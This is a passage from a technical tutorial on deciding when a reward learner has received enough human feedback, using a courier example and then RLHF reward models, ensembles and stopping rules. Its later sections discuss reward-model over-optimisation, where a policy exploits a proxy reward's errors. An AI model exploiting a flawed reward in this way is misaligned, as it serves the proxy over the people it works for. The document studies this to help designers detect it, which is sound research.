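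The survey also describes a simpler safeguard, which is to assume a fixed error probability. Suppose the courier assumes that one answer in ten is a coin toss. Then no single answer can change the odds by a factor of more than 19. With β = 5, the courier is only 94.4% sure after its first answer, which is below α = 0.95, so it asks again.

Asking some questions twice can reveal that the learner has overrated the teacher. In the example with two rewards, two answers to the same question should differ 1.3% of the time at β = 5 and 39% of the time at β = 1. Ten repeated questions would therefore produce almost no contradictions at β = 5 and about four at β = 1. Some time should pass before a question is repeated, or the householder may just give the answer they remember.

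### A reward that the model leaves out

Suppose a member of the household works nights and sleeps in a room above the gravel path. Noise is not among the courier's features. The true values are 2 for the lawn, 8 for the path and 10 for the road, which fits none of h1 to h4. With β at 0.5, the householder's answers and each hypothesis's predictions are as follows:

| Answer | Householder | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
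|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road over path | 73% | 18% | 5% | 12% | 99% |
| Path over lawn | 95% | 95% | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Road over lawn | 98% | 82% | 82% | 8% | 82% |
| Divergence over the three questions (nats) | 0 | 0.85 | 1.83 | 4.21 | 3.49 |

The last row gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log of the ratio between the real probability of an answer and the predicted one. It measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the householder. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their predictions, so after each round of the three questions

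```
average change in log( P(h) / P(h') )  =  divergence of h'  −  divergence of h
```

The log-odds of h1 therefore rise by about 0.98 per round against h2 and by 2.64 against h4. After ten rounds, h1 is typically thousands of times as probable as any other hypothesis. More generally, Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect* that, under broad conditions, when the truth is not among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest divergence from it.

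The posterior entropy falls to zero, and so does the VaR, because the path is the best route under h1. The path's true nEVD is 0.6, which is twice an ε of 0.3. No amount of further feedback of this kind would correct the mistake.

The courier also stops quickly. If it cycles through the questions in the order of the table and the householder always gives the more likely answer, the regret rule at α = 0.95 stops after the eighth answer. By then the householder has compared the road with the path three times and said each time that the road is better. The courier takes the path anyway, because h4, the only hypothesis that predicts those answers, badly mispredicts the comparisons of the path with the lawn.

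### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer β together with the reward. If no reward explains a person's behaviour well, the most probable β is low for every reward, and the robot can flag the problem and ask for clarification. They consider only weight vectors of length 1 so that the values of β are comparable.

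In one example, a robot arm moves a cup to a table. The robot knows three features: efficiency, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from a laptop. Distance from the person's body is not among them, and when a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the body, the posterior spread over all the rewards at the lowest values of β. After a somewhat clumsy human demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot still identified the correct reward, with a moderately high β.

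For corrections, they needed a faster method. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows. It then estimates

```
β = k / ( 2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push) )
```

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, effort is its squared size and λ is how much people mind the effort. A large wasted effort suggests that the person was trying to change something else. In one test, a person kept turning the cup upright while the robot knew only about distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot learned a false preference about the table and its movements began to oscillate. With the estimated β, it largely ignored the pushes. It didn't learn to keep the cup upright, but it didn't become confident in the wrong reward either.

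This wouldn't reliably protect the courier. If it fits β as well, the best value for h1 drops only from 0.5 to about 0.31, and h1 is still the best hypothesis. The night worker looks like a slightly careless person who prefers the path. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a preference outside the model can pass for slight noise, and that the risk grows as the model becomes more expressive. They think only much more, and more varied, feedback can resolve this.

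### Teaching in one setting and acting in another

The regret bound applies to the start states and dynamics the learner used to compute it. Suppose the courier's policy is optimal from the front gate but has a regret of 2 from the back gate, and a random policy has a regret of 2 from either. If 5% of deliveries start at the back gate, the nEVD is 0.05. If roadworks raise that share to 50%, the nEVD rises to 0.5, although neither the policy nor the householder has changed.

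A new option can have the same effect. Under belief A, the courier could stop without distinguishing h1 from h2, because the path was best under both. Suppose an alley then opens that is worth 11 under h1 and 5 under h2. If h1 is true, the path now has a regret of 1 and a random choice has a regret of 3, so the path's nEVD is 0.33. The VaR rises from 0 to 0.33, which exceeds the ε of 0.3, so the courier has to resume asking in order to distinguish h1 from h2.

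In both cases, the courier can recompute the bound from its existing posterior, as long as the householder's reward is the same and the features describe the new situation. It needs more feedback only if the new bound is too high. It makes sense to store the posterior samples with the policy and to record which start states and dynamics the bound covers.

The basic form of PAC-EIG, described by Bajgar and colleagues, offers some protection in advance because it targets a small immediate regret in every state. They note that this makes a policy robust to the choice of start state. The variant weighted by visits lacks this robustness.

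Repetitive feedback is a related problem, but it affects the rules differently. If the model is correct, the posterior stays wide wherever feedback has taught the learner nothing, so the VaR stays high. The regret rule can stop too early when the model generalizes too far. If the householder always demonstrates on a dry day, a courier with a single feature for "path" will apply what it learned to an icy path with full confidence. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features and that the robot can map the person's behavior onto its own states and actions. A person who steps over a flowerbed may be demonstrating a shortcut that a robot on wheels can't take.

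### Teachers who disagree or share a bias

Suppose two adults in the household have rewards h1 and h4. Each answers half the comparisons, and the courier pools their answers as if they came from one person. On average, the log-odds of h1 against h4 rise by 0.8 per round of three questions. After 40 rounds, the courier is nearly certain of h1 in almost every case. It takes the path, which has an nEVD of 2.25 for the adult who wants it kept clear for the toddler. If the household weighs both adults equally, the road is worth 8 on average and the other two routes, including the path, are worth 5 each. The path's nEVD is then 1.5, which is worse than a random choice.

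If the courier records who gave each answer, the disagreement is easy to see. One adult prefers the path to the road 82% of the time, and the other 1%. The learner can then keep a separate posterior for each adult and stop only when its policy is acceptable to both, or acceptable under an agreed weighting of their rewards, though no stopping rule can determine what that weighting should be.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse a different case, in which there is one correct reward and each of M sources deviates from it. In every episode, the learner compares its own behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy and receives one answer from each source. For each source, the differences between its answer probabilities and the ideal ones add up to at most ω over K episodes. Regret here means the shortfall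 in the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the learner's behaviour to the reference, summed over all episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove these rates:

```
no algorithm can guarantee less than:           max( √(K/M), ω )
their algorithm achieves:                       √(K/M) + ω
pooling answers as if unbiased can cost:        min( ω·√K, K )
```

If each source is off by 0.02 on average over 10,000 episodes, ω is 200. The statistical term √(K/M) falls from 100 with one source to 10 with 100 sources, but ω stays at 200, so even 100 sources can't guarantee an average regret per episode below the order of 0.02. For simple pooling, the formula exceeds K, so in the worst case the regret may never improve. The algorithm of Shi and colleagues avoids this by giving less weight to past comparisons about which it was uncertain.

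These are worst-case rates for learning over many episodes, not for deciding when to stop. Still, they imply that a learner can't guarantee an ε smaller than its teachers' average bias, however many answers it collects. All differences between sources also count as errors in these rates, which would misdescribe the two adults.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level*, fitting β generally reduced regret when simulated people were short-sighted or attended mainly to the most intense moments, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. With strong optimism, no reward in the model explained the behaviour well. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model could fit the behaviour closely, but many rewards fitted about equally well. Learning with a fitted β therefore still did worse than learning with the correct model of the bias. A close fit is weak evidence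 that the learner has found the right reward.

### A sampler that misses part of the posterior

Running several Markov chains guards against missing a cluster of rewards only if at least one chain starts close enough to find it. Suppose a chain would find the "keep the path clear for the toddler" cluster from 20% of the possible starting points. Four chains with random starts would all miss it 41% of the time, and they would then agree with one another. It takes 14 chains to bring that chance below 5%.

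It is more efficient to start a chain at each reward that would make the current policy disastrous. If a chain stays near its starting reward, the cluster there is real, and the designers have to work out how much probability it holds. They can also calculate, without sampling, how well that reward explains the feedback.

Faster approximations can miss much more. Bayesian methods for large tasks often replace sampling with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues compared two such methods with a sampler, ValueWalk, on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds. In each cell, they checked whether the true reward was within the method's 90% interval:

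| Method | True rewards within the 90% interval | Return (0 = random, 100 = optimal) |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (sampling) | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL (their variational method) | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL (an earlier variational method) | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL's intervals are too narrow because it ties the reward to a single estimate of the action values, which leaves out uncertainty about which actions are best. On a 3 × 3 grid, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine cells, where sampling gave values between 40 and 64. A regret rule that used this posterior could compute a very small VaR for a policy that does worse than random. The experiments didn't include a stopping rule, but AVRIL's active learning stalled after ten queries.

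QVIRL had accurate 90% intervals but did worse than ValueWalk in the tail. The policy it chose to do well in the worst 10% of cases scored 50 in those cases, compared with 62 for ValueWalk. A 95% VaR depends on the tail, so accurate 90% intervals aren't enough to validate it. QVIRL also describes action values with a normal distribution, which has only one peak, so it can't represent two separate clusters of values.

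### Which rules each cause defeats

In this table, "yes" means that the cause can make the rule stop too early.

| Cause | Regret bound | Entropy or information gain | Unchanged policy | Held-out agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β too high | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| True reward missing from the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Repetitive feedback, correct model | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
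| New start states, dynamics or options | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled teachers who disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systematic error by the teacher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Part of the posterior missing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

When feedback is repetitive, an information-gain rule stops once the available questions would provide no new information, but a limit on entropy keeps the learner asking. Held-out agreement is vulnerable to fewer of these causes than the other rules because it compares the policy with what people actually did. The night worker would demonstrate the road about as often as model-based rules would predict the path, so a held-out set of reasonable size would seldom match the courier's policy. But a small held-out set can match the policy by luck, and even a large one contains the teacher's systematic errors.

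### Checking feedback against the model's forecasts

A posterior predictive check tests whether the learner's own model could have produced the feedback it received. The learner draws a reward from the posterior, simulates the person's answers under that reward and the assumed β, and repeats this many times. It then compares the real and simulated answers on some feature, such as how often the road was chosen over the path.

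The choice of feature matters a great deal. Suppose the night worker has answered each question ten times and chosen the road over the path seven times. Under h1, the probability of seven or more is about 1 in 2,100. A check that lumps all 30 answers together would be much less sensitive. It would find about eight answers that are unlikely under h1, compared with an expected four or so, and that could pass for an unlucky session. Designers should therefore check each type of question, teacher, feature and location separately, while allowing for the extra false alarms that more checks produce.

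The check has little power when the learner stops early. After the eight answers in the earlier example, the posterior gives a probability of 2.4% to three out of three answers favoring the road. This is low enough to justify a few more questions, but not low enough to reject the model when there are three questions to check. A learner that assumes β = 5 and stops after one answer leaves nothing to check. This is a good reason to require a minimum amount of feedback, including some repeated questions, even if the stopping rule would end sooner.

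The worst-case test based on recorded forecasts can also check the model, and it stays valid when the learner checks after every answer. The forecasts come from a separate tally for each question. If the road has beaten the path in k of n comparisons, the forecast probability that it will win the next one is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The courier rejects a hypothesis once the probability of the actual answers under the tally's forecasts is at least 20 times their probability under the hypothesis.

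Suppose the night worker prefers the road to the path seven times out of ten, and always prefers both to the lawn. The ratio for h1 is then about 21, and those for the other three are far higher. The courier can reject all four hypotheses and conclude that its model is wrong, even though its posterior assigns h1 a probability close to 1. The tally works only when questions repeat, so a large task would require a more flexible forecaster, such as one that groups similar questions.

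### Simulated teachers who break the assumptions

Designers can test the whole procedure, including its stopping rule, before a real person teaches the learner. They choose a true reward, simulate a teacher, let the learner ask questions until it stops, and compute its true regret. If both the reward and the answers are drawn from the learner's own model, a share of premature stops above 1 − α points to an error in the code or the sampler. The test on 100 gridworlds that revealed AVRIL's flaws is a good example to follow.

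The designers then break one assumption at a time. They can halve the teacher's β, hide a feature from the learner, make the teacher short-sighted or optimistic, mix two teachers, or change the start states after teaching. If 59 runs under one condition produce no premature stops, the rate of premature stops is below 5% with 95% confidence. A few premature stops may be tolerable when the teacher is severely biased. If they are frequent when the teacher is only slightly careless, the designers should lower the β that the learner assumes or add an error probability to its model of the teacher.

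These simulations measure how sensitive the rule is only to mistakes the designers thought of, and they can't show how common those mistakes are among real people.

### Audits with fresh feedback

An audit uses new feedback that the learner neither trained on nor chose. A learner that picks its own questions avoids topics where its uncertainty is low, so confident mistakes are most likely to go uncorrected there. The audit should draw cases at random from those the robot will encounter, including different times of day, start points and household members.

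Comparing the robot's planned behaviour with a good alternative is especially useful because the answer bears directly on regret. In the night worker's household, the courier could ask the householder to choose between its planned route along the path and the route along the road. Its posterior predicts that the householder will choose the road 18% of the time, but the actual rate is 73%. Ten such answers would usually expose the problem.

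Auditing with a different type of feedback from the one used in teaching also helps. A person who overlooks noise when comparing routes on a screen may notice it as soon as the robot drives over the gravel. If the audit fails, adding its answers to the training data may not be enough, because the posterior could return to the same wrong hypothesis. The designers need to find out which assumption failed, then run another audit with new cases.

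### Errors that leave no trace in the feedback

All of these checks use what people say and do. If two situations would lead people to give the same feedback with the same probabilities, no calculation on that feedback can distinguish them, and any stopping rule will stop the learner equally often in both.

Suppose a householder believes that the toddler never plays on the path during deliveries, and is mistaken. They answer exactly as someone with reward h1 would, though a courier on the path will do the harm that h4 describes. The posterior predictive check passes, the repeated answers agree, and an audit with the same householder confirms the path. The same is true of a missing feature that never varied during teaching and auditing, such as ice in a household that taught its robot in summer. (A preference that changes after deployment would also escape these checks.)

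More feedback from the same source can't help in such cases. The householder would have to learn something new, for instance from a neighbour who has seen where the toddler plays, or from a record of near misses on the path.

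## Feedback for language models and other large networks

Engineers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adapt a large language model to people's wishes. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and engineers fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model is a neural network that gives each response a score. Engineers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The reward model predicts people's choices with the same Boltzmann formula the courier used for comparisons. RLHF researchers call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. In principle, engineers could use the regret rule to decide when they have enough comparisons, but some of its steps are infeasible with networks this large.

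### Where the exact calculation fails

The courier could list its four hypotheses, and a learner with only a few weights can use a Markov chain to sample from its posterior. A reward model may have billions of weights, which is far too many for this method.

The rule also needs the best policy for each sampled reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) report in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for Atari video games takes more than 10 hours on a graphics processor to produce one posterior sample, because it has to train a new policy for every reward it evaluates. At that rate, the minimum of 59 samples would take about 25 days, and the learner would need a new set after each piece of feedback.

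A language model that trains against a reward model also drifts towards responses unlike any that people compared, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on those responses. The courier's three routes, by contrast, stay the same however hard it optimises.

The missing best policy is the easiest of these problems to get around. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. The best policy for any sampled reward is then to return the response which that reward rates highest. Designers can therefore compute a regret bound without any further training:

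1. For each of several hundred prompts, draw a pool of n responses from the starting model.
2. Score every response under every sampled reward.
3. For each sampled reward, average three numbers over the prompts: the best score in the pool, the score of the response the system would return, and the mean score of the pool.
4. Compute one nEVD per sampled reward from these averages, sort the results and read off the bound as before.

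For language models, the baseline is the starting model instead of a random policy. Random strings of words would be so bad that any fluent model would have an nEVD near 0, like the courier that had only learned to avoid the pond.

When engineers use reinforcement learning instead, they usually subtract a penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the new model and the starting model. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the known formula for the best policy under this penalty, which reweights each response of the starting model by exp(r/λ). It follows that the best achievable value, penalty included, is

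```
V_best = λ · log( average of exp(r/λ) over the starting model's responses )
```

This also requires no training, but the average may depend on responses that are too rare to sample. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, most of the average comes from responses about 1/λ standard deviations above the mean. At λ = 0.5 that is 2 standard deviations, and a few hundred responses would include some that high. Li and Yan cite λ values of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. On the same scale, the average would then depend on responses 50 to 100 standard deviations above the mean. An estimate from ordinary samples would make both V_best and the regret too low, so the learner could stop too early.

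### A Bayesian last layer

Bayesian REX, a method by Brown and colleagues, makes sampling from the posterior practical by sampling only the weights in the last layer of the reward network. The network first learns 64 features of the game screen from ranked demonstrations and from side tasks, such as predicting which action led from one screen to the next. The method then freezes these features and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. With 66 preference labels, a laptop drew 100,000 samples of the weights in about five minutes.

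Evaluating a policy under every sample is also fast, because the reward is a weighted sum of features. This gives the distribution of the policy's value but not of its regret, which would still require finding the best policy for each sample. The second definition of sufficiency, improvement over an existing policy, only requires evaluating the two policies, so it is often more practical for large networks.

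In the game Breakout, the method gave these results before and after the learner received two more ranked demonstrations:

| Policy | True score | Predicted mean, before | 5% quantile, before | Predicted mean, after | 5% quantile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest partly trained player | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Best partly trained player | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP policy | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
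| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the lower bound ranked the idle policy above the weakest player and put the best policy, the MAP policy, last. The MAP policy reached parts of the game that none of the demonstrations had shown, so high uncertainty about it was justified. The learner then received two more demonstrations, one game played by the MAP policy, ranked above all the others, and one by the idle policy, ranked below them. This feedback on the policies being compared corrected the ranking, which the original 66 labels had not settled.

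These experiments show that the bounds can rank policies sensibly. They don't show that the true value is above the 5% quantile 95% of the time, since the learned reward and the game score have different units. With frozen features, the learner also doesn't account for the possibility that those features are the wrong ones, so it can make the same mistake as the courier that had no feature for noise.

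For an entropy rule, designers can approximate the posterior over the last layer with a normal distribution (a Laplace approximation). Its entropy is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, plus a constant. A comparison between responses with feature vectors φ1 and φ2, where the model gives the first a probability p of winning, adds the following to the Fisher information, which is roughly the inverse of the covariance:

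```
p(1 − p) · (φ1 − φ2)(φ1 − φ2)ᵀ
```

A comparison with an obvious winner teaches little, because the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 for an even match to 0.01 when the winner is 99% certain. Comparing two nearly identical responses also teaches little, because their features hardly differ. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose comparisons for language models by the Fisher information of the last layer, and recommend pairs that cover a wide range of features and differ moderately in reward. By the information-gain rule, a learner could stop when no available pair would add much information. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cautions that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

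### Ensembles

A more common substitute is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Disagreement among the models serves as a measure of uncertainty. To save computation, the models can share one large network and differ only in their last layers or in small add-on modules (LoRA adapters). According to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles of adapters protect better against exploitation of the reward model than ensembles of last layers.

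Designers can use the ensemble's members as posterior samples in the regret procedure above, and can estimate a question's information gain from how much the members' predicted answers differ. But ensembles tend to be small. Suppose the system's policy is optimal according to four of five members and has an nEVD of 2 according to the fifth. Even if the members were independent posterior samples, the largest of five values would be above the 95% quantile only 23% of the time. With 95% confidence, five samples can give an upper bound only on the 55% quantile.

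The ensemble members also aren't posterior samples. Each is a best fit to the same data, and they share whatever they learned from their common training. To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences to get 25 reward models. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest of these models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as the policy trained against one of them.

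Ensembles whose members had different pretraining were more robust than ensembles whose members shared it, and both were more robust than single models. But neither kind prevented exploitation entirely. All the members had similar biases, so summaries became too short when the policy optimised for factual accuracy and too long when it optimised for quality. A regret bound based on disagreement among the members would be low in these cases, because the members agree.

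*RewardUQ* (2026) provides tests for whether a reward model's uncertainty is calibrated. The model gives each response an interval of plausible scores, and its prediction of which of two responses is better counts as "confident" if their intervals don't overlap. One measure is the share of predictions that are confident and wrong. Another groups comparisons by predicted probability and checks whether the rate at which people chose a response lies within the predicted bounds. The second measure penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so a model whose bounds are always 0 and 1 would get a perfect score. Designers also need to check how often the model is confident and right.

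*RewardUQ* compared common methods in this way and found that the model's size and starting point mattered most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models, and the paper suggests that starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards would often have been better. A reward model that is well calibrated on held-out comparisons may still be poorly calibrated on the optimised policy's responses, because they differ from the responses in those comparisons.

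### Amortised inference from several types of feedback

*MAVRL* trains a network to output the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the reward for every action in every state. It uses amortised variational inference, which means the network learns to approximate the posterior once and can then be applied to any state without running a new MCMC chain. The network learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, using a separate model of how people give each type of feedback. On gridworlds, *MAVRL* took about 5 seconds, compared with 155 for MCMC, and it also runs on continuous tasks where MCMC is infeasible.

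The entropy is easy to compute from the variances. For a regret rule, designers would sample rewards from the network and evaluate policies under each sample. *MAVRL* draws the error for each step independently, which could make the regret bound far too low for long tasks. If the error at each of 100 steps has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total error has a standard deviation of 1 when the errors are independent, because they largely cancel, but 10 when the same mistake affects every step equally.

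Another reason for caution is that *MAVRL* builds on AVRIL, the variational method whose intervals were too narrow, and keeps its link between the reward and a single estimate of the action values, at least for demonstrations and stops. *MAVRL*'s maps of uncertainty look plausible, with low variance along the demonstrated routes and high variance elsewhere, and its lay summary presents this uncertainty as a sign of scarce or contradictory feedback. But the main experiments measure the policy's return and the distance to the true reward, so they don't show how often the intervals are right.

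In a gridworld with a sparse reward, combining all four types of feedback also produced an approximately optimal policy with an imperfectly learned reward. The learned reward was still at a distance of 0.38 from the true one, on a scale where 0 means equivalent.

### How collection ends in practice

Collection usually ends because the budget runs out, accuracy on held-out comparisons levels off, or the trained model does well enough in evaluations. Li and Yan observe that most RLHF researchers collect comparisons once, from fixed models, and then train on that dataset. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names two main challenges in collecting preference data: its cost and complexity, and the need for comparisons of responses from the model being trained. Setting a budget in advance addresses the cost but can't ensure that the data are sufficient.

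Held-out accuracy is easy to track but, like held-out agreement, hard to interpret when people's answers are noisy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and added Bradley–Terry noise to its preferences, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Even the reward that generated those labels would therefore be only 66.4% accurate on them. A team whose reward model levels off at 66% accuracy can't tell from that number whether the model is perfect or has merely stopped improving.

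The held-out set is often too small as well. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy of about 70%, the 95% margin of error is nearly 3 percentage points, which can hide a real improvement. With 10,000 comparisons, it is still about 0.9 points.

Evaluations of the trained model are better in one respect, because they test the responses it now writes. A typical measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's response to the starting model's. The win rate is close to the baseline definition of sufficiency, but it ignores how much worse the new model's response is when it loses. The judge is often another model. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge, then added a second judge that was not trained on the preference data, in case the first shared the errors of the models it was judging.

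### How reward grows with the number of labels

Experiments on label counts usually replace people with a "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller "proxy" model learns from those labels, and researchers treat the gold scores as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did barely better than chance. A team that checked at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 labels would have seen a plateau before the proxies had learned much. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as much data helped substantially.

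Aouad and colleagues studied the question with newer models and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons M, they trained a proxy, used it for best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest average gold score for any n. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M, and 57.1% for M. The difference between √(log M) and log M was not statistically significant for this proxy, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger ones.

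On such a curve, going from 600 to 1,200 labels raises √(log M) by 0.13, and going from 150,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.10. The second doubling gives about three-quarters of the benefit of the first but requires 250 times as many additional labels. Plotted against the number of labels, the curve soon looks flat, but it never levels off, so a rule that waits for a plateau will stop at a point determined by its tolerance. It is more useful to ask whether the next doubling would bring enough benefit to justify collecting the labels.

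Every prompt in the experiment had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts. A team that collects more labels on the same prompts may gain less.

How a team chooses comparisons also affects how many it needs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that choosing pairs adaptively was significantly more efficient than choosing them at random when labels were scarce. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses pairs with an uncertainty-aware reward model that it updates after every batch. It trains a separate reward model to evaluate the resulting dataset, so the evaluation doesn't depend on the model that chose the pairs. It also makes sense to use a separate model when deciding whether to stop collecting feedback.

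### Optimising too hard

A proxy that is accurate on ordinary responses can still fail when a policy searches for responses it overrates. Gao and colleagues measured this by optimising policies against proxies and tracking the gold score, which first rose and then fell. They call the decline over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

```
gold score = a·√K − b·K,     with K = log n − (n − 1)/n
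```

Here K is the KL divergence from the starting model in nats, a describes how fast the score rises at first, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation sets in. The score peaks at √K = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to experiments with n up to 1,000, then successfully used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve and used much more KL for the same improvement, so a limit on K chosen for one method can't be used for the other.

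More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1 and that additional labels lower b from 0.25 to 0.15:

| Responses per prompt (n) | K in nats | Gold score, fewer labels | Gold score, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

The additional labels hardly matter with four responses per prompt, but they more than double the score with 60,000. How much feedback is enough therefore depends on how hard the policy will be optimised against the reward model. A team can't determine this from held-out accuracy, which doesn't involve the policy. If the team later optimises harder, a dataset that was sufficient may no longer be.

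Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. This would make held-out performance more informative. However, the 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues had similar accuracy but led to different policies, which suggests the opposite. The two results are compatible if validation loss predicts robustness on average while individual models vary widely. A team that deploys one policy trained on one reward model should give more weight to this variation than to the average.

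Aouad and colleagues provide a theory of how labels and optimisation interact. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of them admissible. For any policy within K nats of the starting model, however it uses the M comparisons, the average gain over the starting model is at most

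```
σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The policy can't do better than pick the best response for which there is evidence, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The K term reflects the limit on how selective the policy may be.

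They also construct a dataset and policy that nearly reach the bound, but with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). The gains in the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2. The corresponding numbers of labels differ much more, as one can see by solving for M with p = 1:

| K in nats | Approximate n | Labels needed at the very least | Labels sufficient by the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
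| 5 | 400 | 74 | 11,000 |
| 8 | 8,100 | 1,500 | 4.4 million |
| 10 | 60,000 | 11,000 | 240 million |

If p is 0.01, the first count grows by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10,000. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the theory is no use for choosing a label count. It does indicate that the number of labels has to grow exponentially with K, by a factor of between 2.7 and 7.4 for each additional nat.

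In this theory, too much optimisation wastes effort but never lowers the gold score, because the proxy is the average reward under the exact posterior, and the policy that is best for that average has the highest expected gold reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore comes from reward models that are not exact posterior averages, a group that includes all the substitutes above. Aouad and colleagues used neither human labels nor reinforcement learning in their experiments. They list both as future work, along with choosing comparisons adaptively.

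### No stopping rule with a regret guarantee

A short search of papers from 2025 onward found no published stopping rule for language-model feedback that guarantees a limit on regret. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) comes close by guaranteeing how many labels its method of choosing pairs needs. This number depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, and the paper claims to be the first with such a result for this kind of active learning. But that difficulty is generally unknown when the true rewards are unknown, so the learner would still need a separate test to detect when it has reached that number.

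Other papers bound cumulative regret, the total shortfall over T rounds of asking and learning. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that this total can grow as slowly as log T. Dividing the total by T gives an average that shrinks over time, but calculating a stopping point from it requires knowing the constants in the bound. One term in Li and Yan's bound is proportional to A²·√(T log T), where A is the number of possible answers. With only 1,000 possible answers and all other constants set to 1, making that term alone less than 0.1 per round takes about 4 × 10^15 comparisons.

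Li and Yan's paper is more useful for its counterexample, which has three possible answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. An earlier algorithm draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy and favours answers that might be much better than they have so far proved to be. With a probability of at least 16%, it gets stuck comparing the two worthless answers with each other. If rewards can be at most 1 and λ is 0.05, its policy then stays at least 0.5 below the best one for about 240 million rounds. Held-out comparisons from the same policy would not show the problem. Accuracy on them would level off at 50%, the best any reward model could do, because the two answers are equally good. Li and Yan avoid this by comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the comparisons reduce the uncertainty that matters for improving the policy.

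## Setting up a stopping rule and revising it after deployment

No stopping rule is safe on its own, so designers need a procedure that combines several safeguards and lets them reconsider, once the learner is acting, whether it has received enough feedback. Suppose the courier will make 10,000 deliveries, about three a day for nine years, and that answering one question is as bad for the householder as losing 5 units of reward.

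### The steps in order

1. State the harm of a bad policy and the cost of a question, in the same units if possible. If h4 is true, taking the path loses 9 units per delivery, or 90,000 in all. Irreversible harm, such as an injury to the toddler, needs a separate limit, because an average over thousands of deliveries would hide it.
2. Choose ε, α and the risk measure from those two figures. If the bad cases differ a lot in severity, CVaR suits the task better than VaR.
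3. Fix a minimum amount and spread of feedback. In a household with two adults, each could compare all three pairs of routes twice, some days apart, which makes 12 answers and costs 60 units. Set a maximum too, and decide what the robot will do if it gets there without a declaration, such as keeping to an older policy that already works.
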